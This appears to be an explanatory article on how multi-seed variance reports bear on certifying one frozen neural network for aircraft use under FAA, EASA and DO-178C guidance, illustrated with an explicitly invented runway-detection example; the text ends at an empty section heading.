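# Multi-seed evidence and the certification of a single trained model

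## Fielded models, random seeds and what a certificate covers

Training a neural network involves chance. A developer who runs the same training code twice on the same data, changing only the number that starts the random number generator, gets two different networks. That number is the *seed*. In a multi-seed study, researchers repeat the training with several seeds and compare the results to find out how much a score depends on luck. Certification, in which an authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a product for use, concerns only one trained network, with its contents fixed, inside a particular product. An assessor judging that network may find a multi-seed study among the evidence.

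### How the seed shapes a model

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as "runway occupied". The numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, are called weights. The training program starts with random weights, runs a small batch of examples with known answers through the network, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with further batches, usually going through the full set of examples many times. The developer then measures performance on test data, which are examples kept out of training.

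According to *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), changing the seed changes the starting weights and the order of the batches. Jordan's *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) adds the random alterations, such as mirror-image flips, that many developers apply to training images. The code, data, architecture (the layout of the network), settings and stopping rule stay the same. Together they make up the *training procedure*, which produces a model when given a seed. A model from the same procedure with a different seed is a *sibling model*, and the spread of models, or of their scores, over all seeds is the *seed distribution*.

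Even when two runs learn from the same data, a tiny difference early in training can lead them to different solutions. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed this in *The Butterfly Effect*. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and trained both copies onwards with identical batches and no other source of randomness. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different solutions, but the same change made later was not. They judged this partly by blending the two finished sets of weights. When the copies had diverged, the blends did worse on the training data than the originals, a sign that the two were not minor variants of one solution. Networks already trained on another task were far more stable, though a large enough disturbance separated them too. Changing the seed of a new network changes almost all of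 its starting weights, which is a much bigger disturbance than altering one.

This sensitivity complicates record-keeping, because even the same seed may not reproduce the same model. Graphics processors carry out many operations in parallel and can finish them in a different order each time, which changes the rounding of the results. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) gives this as one reason why runs with the same seed differ. Identifying a model therefore requires its file of weights, since a recorded seed is not enough.

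In practice, models trained with different seeds give different answers on some inputs, even when their scores are nearly equal. Different weights alone do not guarantee this, since some rearrangements of a network leave its outputs unchanged. Jordan trained 60,000 networks to convergence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points, yet 36.2% of the networks classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. For images like these, the choice of seed largely determines whether the model will be right. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry to a research competition, models that differed only in the seed disagreed on 16 to 32 of 1,000 test items.

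This is usually called predictive multiplicity. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses the term both for models trained on the same data and for models trained on different samples. The rate at which two models disagree is their churn. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two models' error rates. It also notes that accuracy does not otherwise determine churn, because two imperfect models may agree on every input, including those they get wrong. If each of two models errs on one input in 1,000, they disagree on at most two inputs in 1,000 and possibly on none.

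### What a variance report contains

A *variance report* gives the mean and spread of scores over several siblings. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) recommended reporting the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum, after an experiment with 10,000 seeds on a small image classifier. Accuracy averaged 90.02% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. The seed alone produced this gap, though Picard noted that computer-vision researchers would widely regard one of that size as a significant improvement in method.

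A neural network on an aircraft might, for example, examine images from a forward-facing camera during the approach to landing and have to report when another aircraft or a vehicle is on the runway. A *demand* is an occasion on which a model must give a correct answer, which in this example is one approach to an occupied runway. The *failure probability* is the chance that the model misses the aircraft or vehicle on a demand drawn at random from its stated conditions of use, including the airports, weather and light in which it will operate. An early trial that tested five siblings on the same 10,000 recorded demands might produce the following report, in which the figures are invented.

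| Sibling | Misses in 10,000 demands | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.06% |
| B | 9 | 0.09% |
| C | 4 | 0.04% |
| D | 12 | 0.12% |
| E | 9 | 0.09% |
| Mean | 8.0 | 0.08% |
| Standard deviation | 3.1 | 0.03% |
| Minimum to maximum | 4 to 12 | 0.04% to 0.12% |

The spread in the table mixes real differences between the models with the luck of a finite test. If five models all had a failure probability of 8 in 10,000 and their misses fell independently, their miss counts would still have a standard deviation of about 2.8. The observed 3.1 is hardly more, so the table is very weak evidence that D, which had the most misses, is worse than C, which had the fewest. Jordan proved more generally that, on average, the variance of test scores across seeds overstates the variance of the true error rates. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained longest, the true variance was about one-twentieth of the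 variance in test scores. But Jordan found large real differences between seeds in two cases, when training was unstable and when the test data came from different conditions than the training data.

How much models trained with different seeds differ also depends on which score is reported. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, used four seeds to train a network that stands in for a slow simulation of how a reactor accident unfolds. They scored its predictions on 1,100 held-out accident scenarios by R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for a perfect match, and counted a scenario as failed when R² fell below zero. The median R² was 0.947 with a standard deviation of 0.006 across seeds, so the four models look interchangeable by that measure. The share of failed scenarios was 3.8% with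 a standard deviation of 1.0 points, more than a quarter of the mean. If failures were independent, chance in the test alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points. Some real difference between the models is therefore likely, though four seeds are little evidence of how large it is.

The contrast is starker in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026). Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits and used a proof tool to check, for 100 test images per network, whether any tiny change to the image could alter the answer. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the ten networks. At the size of image change where the spread was widest, the share of images with a successful proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Part of the gap between the two deviations comes from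 the design, because Le and Cao stopped each training run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, which forced the accuracies together. The spread in provable robustness is still wide, and a variance report that gave only accuracy would not have shown it.

Reports that cover only a few seeds can also miss rare bad ones. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, a trial of 468 seeds on a newer type of network found a few with very large errors, while a conventional network was fairly steady. If one seed in a hundred were bad, a report on five seeds would include a bad one only about 5% of the time.

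### What the certificate covers

Aviation law ties approval to a specific design. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), an aircraft's type certificate includes the *type design*, which consists partly of the drawings and specifications that define "the configuration and the design features of the product shown to comply". An applicant may not change an aircraft or part between showing that it complies with certain rules and presenting it for the FAA's own test, unless the FAA authorises the change. The British rule, UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design*, defines the configuration in nearly the same words.

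These provisions do not mention weights, but they apply fairly directly to a neural network. The weights determine how the network responds to each image, so two networks with the same architecture and different weights are two configurations. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call a model static if its weights and architecture do not change after training. When a developer retrains on data gathered in service, they write, "another, new static model" replaces the old one. Under *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European regulator EASA, developers also freeze the model after the learning process, and EASA will not at this stage accept systems that keep learning in use. The *fielded model* is this frozen configuration, the one trained model that the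 authority certifies and the operator puts into service.

Siblings differ from the fielded model in design, unlike aircraft built to one approved design, which vary slightly in manufacture. Every aircraft in the fleet carries an exact copy of the same weights file, while the siblings stay in the developer's archive. Replacing the fielded model with a sibling changes the software, even if the code stays the same. For changes to software the FAA has already approved, its *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) calls for an analysis of the change's impact and of the verification needed to show that the modified software still performs its intended function.

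Regulators are also interested in the training procedure. EASA asks applicants for evidence that the training process is reproducible and for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, and it lists random initialisation as a possible source of instability. A variance report is a natural response, which is one way such a report reaches an assessor who is deciding on a single model.

### DO-178C and the safety case

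Developers usually seek approval for conventional airborne software through DO-178C, a guidance document that the American standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European equivalent is ED-12C. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the document sorts software into five levels by the consequences of failure, from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. Developers must meet a set of objectives for each level from A to D. The FAA accepts DO-178C as one means of showing compliance, though not the only one. DO-178C does not deal specifically with machine learning. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists a companion for that purpose, ED-324, as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes continuing uncertainty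 about how to certify machine learning systems with confidence.

A *safety case* is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its author starts with a top claim, such as that the runway network rarely misses an occupied runway, and breaks it into narrower claims until each can be supported by something checkable, such as a test result. Agogino and colleagues define evidence as a document or other product of development together with a verifiable statement of fact about it. By that definition, a variance report counts as evidence only when someone states which fact it establishes. That fact may belong in the *main argument*, which argues that the product itself has the required property, or in the *confidence argument*, which argues that the evidence for the main argument can be trusted.

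### One model and its siblings

Suppose the runway network is ready for approval. The safety requirement allows at most one miss per 1,000 demands. False alarms on empty runways would come under a separate requirement. The developer has trained twenty siblings by the same procedure and written a variance report on them. The assessor has that report and the frozen weights of the fielded model. The report covers nineteen models besides the fielded one if that model came from the batch, or twenty if the developer trained it separately.

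Once its weights are frozen and its conditions of use are stated, the fielded model has a single failure probability, which is unknown but fixed. Training more siblings would not change it. In the five-sibling trial, the mean miss rate of 0.08% was within the limit, but sibling D's rate of 0.12% was outside it. Passengers on an aircraft carrying D would be exposed to D's true failure probability, not the average of the five. The assessor therefore needs to know what the nineteen or twenty models that will never fly can show about the one that will.

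## Stating whether a claim is about one model or the training procedure

The sentence "The runway network misses fewer than one occupied runway in 1,000" could describe either the weights in the aircraft or what the developer's training code usually produces. Readers of a variance report can easily overlook this ambiguity, because the report's main figure is an average over models and they may mistake it for a property of the product. An assessor can settle the meaning by writing the claim in symbols.

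### Five claims and what follows from each

Let L(s) be the failure probability of the model trained with seed s, where s stands for everything random in a run, including rounding. Lowercase s is the run that produced the fielded model, capital S is a run drawn at random from the seed distribution, and S′ is the next run, which the developer has not yet made. E[...] is the average over seeds, and P(...) is the share of seeds for which a statement is true. The limit c is 0.001 in the runway example.

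| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fielded-model claim | This model's failure probability is within the limit | L(s) ≤ c |
| Average claim | The average failure probability over seeds is within the limit | E[L(S)] ≤ c |
| Next-model claim | The next model's failure probability will be within the limit | L(S′) ≤ c |
| 95% claim | At least 95% of the procedure's models are within the limit | P(L(S) ≤ c) ≥ 0.95 |
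| Every-model claim | All models that the procedure can produce are within the limit | L(r) ≤ c for every seed r |

The every-model claim entails the other four if the fielded model came from the procedure. None of those four entails any other claim in the table, as the invented procedures below show. In each of the first four rows, exactly one claim is true, so that claim cannot entail another. In the last row, all four are true but the every-model claim is false, so even together they do not entail it.

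| Failure probabilities that the procedure produces | Fielded model | Next model | Average | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 in 1% of models, 0.002 in 99% | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0020 | Fielded-model only |
| 0.0005 in 90%, 0.005 in 10% | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00095 | Average only |
| 0.0005 in 1%, 0.002 in 99% | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0020 | Next-model only |
| 0.0001 in 96%, 0.5 in 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0201 | 95% only |
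| 0.0005 in 99%, 0.01 in 1% | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | All except every-model |

A training procedure could plausibly work most of the time and occasionally produce a ruined model. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), eight language models shared an ordinary training recipe and differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Five of them reached a perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

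Claims about the training procedure still support some weaker conclusions about its models. If the average failure rate is at most 0.001, at most 5% of models can fail on 2% or more of demands, because a larger share would raise the average above 0.001 on its own. If the 95% claim is true, and at least 95% of models are within the limit, the next model has at least a 95% chance of being within it, because it is a random draw. However, a 95% chance for the next model does not establish the 95% claim when the seed distribution is uncertain. An assessor who thinks it equally likely that all models pass and that only 90% pass should give the next model a 95% chance of passing, but should give the 95% claim only a 50% chance of being true.

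### MultiBERTs and the step from one model to a procedure

Many experiments on BERT, a Google language model, used the single set of weights that Google released. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *The MultiBERTs* that such results apply to the *artifact*, the particular trained model, and may not apply to the *procedure* that created it. They trained 25 BERT models with different starting weights and data orders.

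The notation L(s) comes from their paper, where it stands for any score, such as accuracy. They summarise a procedure by its average score over seeds, θ = E[L(S)], and estimate θ by averaging the test scores of the models they have. This estimate is uncertain because both the seeds and the test examples are limited samples. Their method, the Multi-Bootstrap, measures the combined uncertainty. It applies to the earlier trial of five siblings on 10,000 recorded demands as follows.

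1. Arrange the results in a grid with a row for each sibling and a column for each demand, and mark every miss.
2. Draw five siblings at random, putting each one back before the next draw. The result might be A, A, C, D and E.
3. Draw 10,000 demands in the same way, and use the same drawn demands for every sibling.
4. Average the misses over the new grid. On the original demands, A, A, C, D and E would average 7.4 misses, compared with 8.0 for the actual five.
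5. Repeat from step 2 many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions) and record how widely the averages scatter around the original one.

The scatter approximates the error in the estimate of θ, so it can be used to calculate a confidence interval. Sellam and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes accurate as the numbers of seeds and test examples grow in a fixed proportion, provided that the squared scores have finite averages. Their proof accounts for the dependence between results that share a seed or a test example. Five siblings are far from that limit. The method is also unreliable when failures are very rare. If no sibling misses anything, every redrawn grid is free of misses too, and the interval has zero width however short the test was.

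The main example in *The MultiBERTs* shows why both sources of uncertainty matter. It uses systems built on the BERT models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and measures how closely each system's choices follow the actual gender balance of occupations. This correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the BERT seed, while accuracy stayed near 62.6%. A test of a single model could therefore have found either a slight bias or a severe one. Further training on sentences with swapped pronouns clearly reduced the average correlation, from 0.423 to 0.261.

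Training from scratch on the swapped sentences seemed to lower the correlation by a further 0.064. The Multi-Bootstrap p-value for this difference was 0.132; the improvement vanished in about 13% of the redraws of both seeds and occupations. The p-value fell to 0.005 when Sellam and colleagues redrew only the seeds and treated the 60 occupations in the test as fixed, and to 0.053 when they redrew only the occupations. A team that treated the occupations as fixed would have announced an improvement that the full analysis does not establish.

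*Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a later study of models that learn from long-term recordings of people and households, applies the same idea by redrawing both the participants and the five training seeds. It also points out that five seeds alone can prove little. Even if all five favour the same method, the smallest p-value its test on seeds can give is 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

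A multi-seed study also has to repeat every part of training that its claim covers. Researchers in machine unlearning, who try to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model, often train one model and then repeat only the removal step, with three to ten seeds. According to *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025), the original training generally needs many seeds as well. The runway developer could make the same mistake by downloading one pre-trained network and varying only the seed of the final training stage. S would then cover only that stage, and the average claim would be about models built on that network.

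### Premises for the inference in each direction

Sellam and colleagues worried about inferring too much about a training procedure from one model. The runway assessor has the opposite problem, having to decide whether to approve one model using a report on many models trained by the same procedure with different seeds. Neither inference is valid without extra premises.

A result from one model supports a claim about the training procedure only if the seed has little effect on the quantity measured. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of language-model training, tries to show this using evidence from a single run. Its example is EAGLE-3, a technique for speeding up text generation. Because the result varied little between prompts and moved by only 1.6 percentage points across the settings tried, the guide treats the one-seed result as reliable to within 2 points.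 It does not extend this reasoning to claims that a method is stable across runs.

Even the limited version is doubtful. Small variation between prompts shows that the measurement of one model is precise, but a model trained from another seed could be just as consistent at a different level, so evidence about the effect of the seed has to come from models trained with other seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) follows the sounder rule that 200 test questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds.

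A claim about a training procedure supports a claim about one deployed model only if that model is an ordinary product of the same procedure. Statisticians call a group of models *exchangeable* if their order carries no information, so that any of them could have been the deployed one. This assumption may fail if a developer picks a model for its test score or changes a setting before the final run.

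Sellam and colleagues trained 25 new models using the original BERT's recipe with minor changes and a newer collection of the text, because the original collection was not available. On most tasks, the original BERT's score lay within the range of the new models' scores. But it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage, so predictions based on their scores would have been wrong on those tasks. Sellam and colleagues suggest that both chance and the differences in training may be responsible.

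Exchangeability alone gives only a probability. If 95% of models are within the limit and the fielded model is exchangeable with the others, it has a 95% chance of being within the limit. A definite conclusion also requires a bound on how much failure probability varies between models. If the average is 0.0008 and no model differs from it by more than 0.0001, the fielded model's failure probability is at most 0.0009.

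Whether the spread is small enough depends on the margin between the average and the limit. Jordan estimated that the true error rates of the longest-trained CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points, which is tiny compared with their average error of about 5.6%. But if a runway procedure had the same standard deviation and an average miss rate of 0.08%, and its miss rates followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of its models would exceed the limit of 0.1%.

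The spread also varies widely between procedures, so a developer cannot use a figure measured on someone else's. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT on the same task, the estimated standard deviation of the true error rate was 0.21 points for the smaller and 2.08 for the larger. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) compares three ways of adapting one small model. On a task called ToolMind, three seeds of the ART method scored between 68.4% and 83.2%, while scores for each of the other two methods varied by no more than 1.6 points. ART's scores varied much less on the other four tasks.

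Models with similar scores can still disagree on individual inputs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured this in 50 language models, trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was generally consistent within each size, except for two outliers among the ten largest models. Yet the answers of models with different seeds had an agreement score of only about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

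### When the training data vary

Statisticians have found a similar gap in cross-validation, a common way of estimating a model's error without a separate test set. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The average of the ten results is the estimate. The developer then usually trains a final model on all the data and reports the estimate as that model's error.

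In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) distinguish two errors that cross-validation might estimate. Err_XY is the error of the final model, trained on the collected features X and outcomes Y. Err is the average error of models trained on all the datasets of the same size that might have been collected. They prove that, in a special case, cross-validation estimates Err more accurately than Err_XY.

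The special case is linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares and evaluated by squared error, where the outcome is a linear function of the features plus independent, normally distributed noise of constant variance. For a given set of features, the cross-validation estimate is then statistically independent of the final model's true error, Err_XY. This is because the estimate depends only on the residuals (the gaps between the data and the fitted line), which are independent of the fitted coefficients that determine the true error. Cross-validation on a different dataset with the same features and fresh outcomes would therefore estimate Err_XY just as well.

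A second theorem does not require the features to be held fixed, but it adds the assumptions that they are normally distributed and that their number grows in proportion to the number of observations, n, while staying below it. The correlation between the estimate and Err_XY then tends to zero. The estimate's mean squared error is larger for Err_XY than for Err, and the gap shrinks no faster than 1/n. If the number of features instead stays fixed as n grows, cross-validation comes to estimate both targets about equally well.

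In *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 90 observations and ten features. The cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors of the final models averaged 0.851, so the estimates were accurate on average. But the two were almost independent across datasets, so a low estimate gave practically no indication that the model trained on that dataset was better than usual.

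The final model's error can still be estimated. Bates and colleagues construct confidence intervals for Err_XY using a modified form of cross-validation, and note that in the linear model these must be wider than intervals for Err. Testing the final model on fresh data also measures Err_XY directly.

These theorems do not apply to neural networks or to seeds. Least squares has a single solution for each dataset when there are more observations than features, so a multi-seed study of it would find no spread, even though the error changes from one dataset to the next. The total variance in error is the sum of the variance between datasets, after averaging over seeds, and the variance between seeds within a dataset. A variance report estimates only the second, and only for the dataset the developer used.

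This is partly an advantage for the assessor. Because the siblings learned from the same images as the fielded model, they resemble it more closely than models trained on other data would. But they also share any faults that come from those images. If the training set contains no snow, all twenty siblings may miss aircraft on snowy runways, and the report will still show consistent results.

### Bounds on an average and bounds on one drawn model

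PAC-Bayes theory offers a rigorous way to move from a claim about an average over models to a claim about one model. It concerns algorithms that turn training data into a probability distribution over models, called the posterior. The classical bound limits the average error over the posterior, which suits a system that draws a new model for every input, as *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains. A *disintegrated* bound applies to one model that the developer draws from the posterior and keeps. In *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021) estimate that switching to the disintegrated form adds about 0.002 to their bound with 5,000 training examples and 95% confidence. That is small for an ordinary image classifier but of the same order as the runway limit. The 95% refers to repetitions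 of both the data collection and the draw, so an unlucky draw can still violate the bound. The developer must also draw the model at random rather than choose it deliberately, as Leblanc and Germain (2025) point out in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*. A variance report cannot replace such a bound, because calculating the bound requires comparing the posterior, in mathematical form, with a distribution fixed before training, and ordinary training supplies only a few samples from the seed distribution.

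### What a probability about one fixed program can mean

Probability can apply to a fielded model even though its weights never change. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe two places where chance can enter. They studied safety systems with two channels. In the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, for example, a software channel of about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler one that does not depend on software, and either can shut the reactor down.

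A complex channel will presumably fail sooner or later. Its program is fixed, so the uncertainty is about which demand will come next. The channel's failure probability is the proportion of failures in an endless sequence of independently chosen demands. L(s) is a probability of this kind.

For a simple channel, Littlewood and Rushby wanted the probability that it was "perfect", meaning that it would never fail. This probability can't be defined over a sequence of demands, because a particular program is either perfect or not. They suggest treating the program as a random draw from all programs, where the problem and the development process determine how likely each program is. The probability of imperfection is then the chance of drawing an imperfect one. P(L(S) ≤ c) has the same structure, where the training procedure corresponds to the development process and the seed determines which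 model is drawn.

Littlewood and Rushby call both kinds of chance "uncertainty in the world", and distinguish them from "uncertainty about the world". For example, tossing a coin many times reduces uncertainty about its bias, but even someone who knows the bias exactly cannot predict the next toss.

The fielded model has already been selected by the time an assessor sees it, so the statement L(s) ≤ c is either true or false. An assessor who gives it a probability of 95% is expressing uncertainty about which it is. The seed distribution can justify that probability until the assessor sees test results for the fielded model.

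The average E[L(S)] is also the probability that a single fielded model will miss on its first demand, as judged by an assessor who knows only that the model is a random draw. For the procedure whose models have a failure probability of 0.0005 in 90% of cases and 0.005 in the other 10%, the average is 0.00095, which is within the limit.

Every aircraft carries the same weights, so over 10,000 demands the operator should expect about 5 misses with a good model and about 50 with a bad one. If each aircraft in a large fleet carried a model trained from a different seed, the fleet's total would be close to the average of 9.5. With one model for the whole fleet, a rule that limited only the average would accept this procedure despite a one-in-ten chance that the fleet would fail five times as often as the requirement allows. A rule that limits L(s) excludes the bad model, provided that the assessor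 can recognise it.

### How far knowledge of the process helps

Littlewood and Rushby warn that knowing how a team built a system is of limited use in estimating its reliability. Engineers have good reason to think that testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) improve software. But they usually know very little about how much these methods help even on average, and generally nothing about how much they helped one particular system, because "the particular can be very different from the average".

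Developers of neural networks can learn much about the average across training runs by running the training code again with different seeds, as Sellam and colleagues did for BERT. The equivalent is impractical for flight software because no company will pay a hundred teams to write the same program. The population of programs from which Littlewood and Rushby imagine one being selected therefore remains hypothetical.

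A single model can still differ from the average, but repeated training makes the size of that difference measurable. The average describes nearly all of Jordan's longest-trained networks well, at least on images like those used in training, but it describes the eight language models in *Through the Looking Glass* poorly. In this respect the warning is too pessimistic about training, because a developer can find out whether it applies to a given procedure and score.

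Testing even twenty siblings can miss rare bad models. If 5% of a procedure's models were bad, a batch of that size would contain none of them about 36% of the time. Each sibling also needs a long test before its failure probability is known well enough to compare with a limit of 0.001, and the developer could use the same demands to test the fielded model.

Repeating the training also repeats only a small part of the development. The random selection that Littlewood and Rushby describe covers the whole process, including how people understood the problem and what they checked. The runway developer wrote the requirements, collected and labelled the images, and chose the architecture only once. If the labellers overlooked unlit vehicles at night, the fielded model and all the other trained models had the same mistake in their training data. A variance report contains no information about those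 parts of the work. The warning applies as fully to the trained network as to handwritten software.

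## Where a variance report fits in DO-178C

The closest match for a variance report in DO-178C is the guidance on qualifying software tools, though it fits only partly. An assessor might file the report under process assurance because it describes what a training procedure tends to produce. But process assurance checks that a team carried out its development activities as planned, and a table of scores from twenty models does not show that they did. The scores of other models also do not verify the model in the aircraft.

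### Quality assurance and development assurance

DO-178C's term for checking activities against plans is *software quality assurance*. The equivalent term is *process assurance* in ARP4754, which covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and in DO-254, which covers electronic hardware. *Development assurance* is much broader and includes requirements, design, testing and version control as well as these checks. EASA uses the term *learning assurance* for its extension to machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, quotes EASA's definition, which begins with "all those planned and systematic actions used to substantiate" that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. A variance report could well be part of development assurance without being process assurance.

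Level D is the lowest DO-178C level with objectives. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a report for the FAA, divides quality assurance at this level into two parts. An independent reviewer confirms that the team's work complied with its approved plans. A conformity review then checks that the finished software and its records are complete and agree with each other.

Suppose the approved plan for the runway network calls for 100 passes through the training images, but the team stops every run after 80. All twenty sibling models depart from the plan in the same way, so their scores may still agree closely. A reviewer would find the discrepancy in the training logs, not in the scores. A team can also follow its plan exactly and get models whose scores vary widely, if the plan describes an unstable procedure.

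The plan might call for a multi-seed study. Quality assurance would then include checking that the team trained the stated number of siblings and reported all of them, including any bad ones. The study's results would not show whether the team had followed the rest of the plan.

### The argument behind the objectives

DO-178C lists what developers must show, but rarely explains why that is enough. Holloway and Graydon, at NASA's Langley Research Center, tried to reconstruct the argument that it is. They kept to the wording of DO-178C and its companion document of explanations, and did not invent a reason for a step when neither document gave one. They produced an *assurance case*, which extends the idea of a safety case to other properties, such as correctness.

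The main argument at Level D concludes that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. It has two premises:

1. The high-level requirements for the software properly reflect the system requirements assigned to it.
2. The executable object code, which is the compiled program that the computer runs, properly implements the high-level requirements.

For the runway network, the limit of one miss per 1,000 demands would become a software requirement, and the developer would have to show that the software loaded in the aircraft meets it. Meeting the requirement is evidence of safety only because a separate safety assessment supports the requirements. If the safety engineers should have required no more than one miss in 10,000, proving one in 1,000 would not make the aircraft safe.

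The conclusion of the confidence argument is that the evidence justifies confidence in the software's correctness. At Level D it rests on planning, verification of the verification results (checks on the tests themselves), configuration management (control over versions), quality assurance and certification liaison (dealings with the authority). Much of what DO-178C adds for more critical software also belongs in this argument, including everything that separates Level A from Level B. The boundary between the confidence argument and the main argument is partly a matter of judgement. Holloway and Graydon first put the detailed low-level requirements that begin at Level C in the main argument, then moved them to the confidence argument, and several DO-178C experts agreed.

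Much of the evidence that DO-178C requires is not directly about the product, so an assessor cannot dismiss a variance report merely because it is not about the fielded model. But the report must help satisfy an objective. DO-178C allows developers to propose their own activities for meeting the objectives, subject to the authority's approval, and a multi-seed study could be one of them. However, DO-178C seldom gives the reason for an objective, so a developer who offers such a study in place of the usual evidence has little basis for showing that it serves the same purpose.

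### Where the weights enter

The developer must decide how to classify the model's weights under DO-178C. If the build process writes the weights into the program as constants, they become part of the executable object code. If the program reads them from a separate file, that file resembles a *parameter data item file*, which holds data, such as a configuration table, that change the software's behaviour without changing its executable code.

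DO-178C's objectives apply to the files that the developer loads into the aircraft's computer. At Level D, the developer must show that the executable object code complies with the high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and conditions, and is compatible with the target computer. Any parameter data item file must be correct and complete. At Level B, the developer must show this with independence, which broadly means that someone other than the file's author checks it. Configuration management must ensure that only authorised versions of these files reach an aircraft, and that the developer knows which version is in which system.

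Neural network weights don't fit this scheme well. An engineer can check each entry in a table of runway lengths against a survey, but no document specifies the correct value of an individual weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that people cannot interpret individual weights, which limits how well developers can trace requirements to parts of the implementation. They also note that the usual measures of test coverage lose their value. At Level C and above, developers must show that their tests exercised every statement in the program, which helps expose code that no requirement explains. In a network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can achieve 100% coverage.

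"Correct" can therefore only describe how the weights behave together, which the developer has to establish mainly by testing the network. A sibling is a different configuration, so testing it does not meet an objective for the fielded file. Holloway and Graydon reach a related conclusion about conventional software. They could not judge in the abstract whether the detailed arguments were adequate, because that depends on what a project's actual records contain. They think this suggests some wisdom in the FAA's long-standing practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

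### Checking the report against each objective

The following table compares the two arguments at Level D with what a variance report on the runway network contains.

| Part of the argument | What the developer must show | What the variance report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The software requirements properly reflect the system requirements | Nothing, though poor scores may reveal that a requirement is hard to meet |
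| Loaded code and data | The files in the aircraft meet the software requirements | A test result for the fielded model if it is one of the siblings in the report; otherwise only results for other files |
| Planning | The team defined its activities and addressed special matters such as tool qualification | Nothing |
| Verification of verification | The tests were adequate | Very little, because testing more models on the same demands does not widen the range of demands |
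| Configuration management | The developer can identify, control and retrieve every version | Nothing |
| Quality assurance | The work complied with the plans, and the product matches its records | Nothing |
| Certification liaison | The developer and the authority agreed on the means of compliance, and the developer supplied the evidence | Nothing, unless they agreed to use the report |

For the row on loaded code and data, suppose the developer had put sibling B from the early five-model trial into service. B's 9 misses in 10,000 demands would be a test result for the fielded model, provided that the team tested B under approved procedures. The other four models' results would not affect it. The mean of 8.0 misses and the standard deviation of 3.1 describe the five models as a group, so they cannot verify any single file.

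Even B's own result may come from a slightly different file from the one that flies. Developers usually train a network on powerful graphics processors, then convert it to run on the aircraft's smaller computer. They may prune it (remove some of its connections) or quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits), and either change can alter its outputs. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* requires developers to assess the effect of such changes and to re-evaluate the converted version, called the *inference model*, on the test data. A variance report that covers only unconverted models does not complete this step for any of them.

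For configuration management, developers of conventional software control the versions of their compilers and other tools so that they can recreate a program exactly from its source code. Retraining a neural network does not reliably recreate the same model, even with the same seed, so the developer has to archive the weights file and record which data, code and settings produced it. A variance report cannot replace the archived file and these records, because it can show only that another run would probably produce a model with a similar score, not the same model.

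### The training program as a tool

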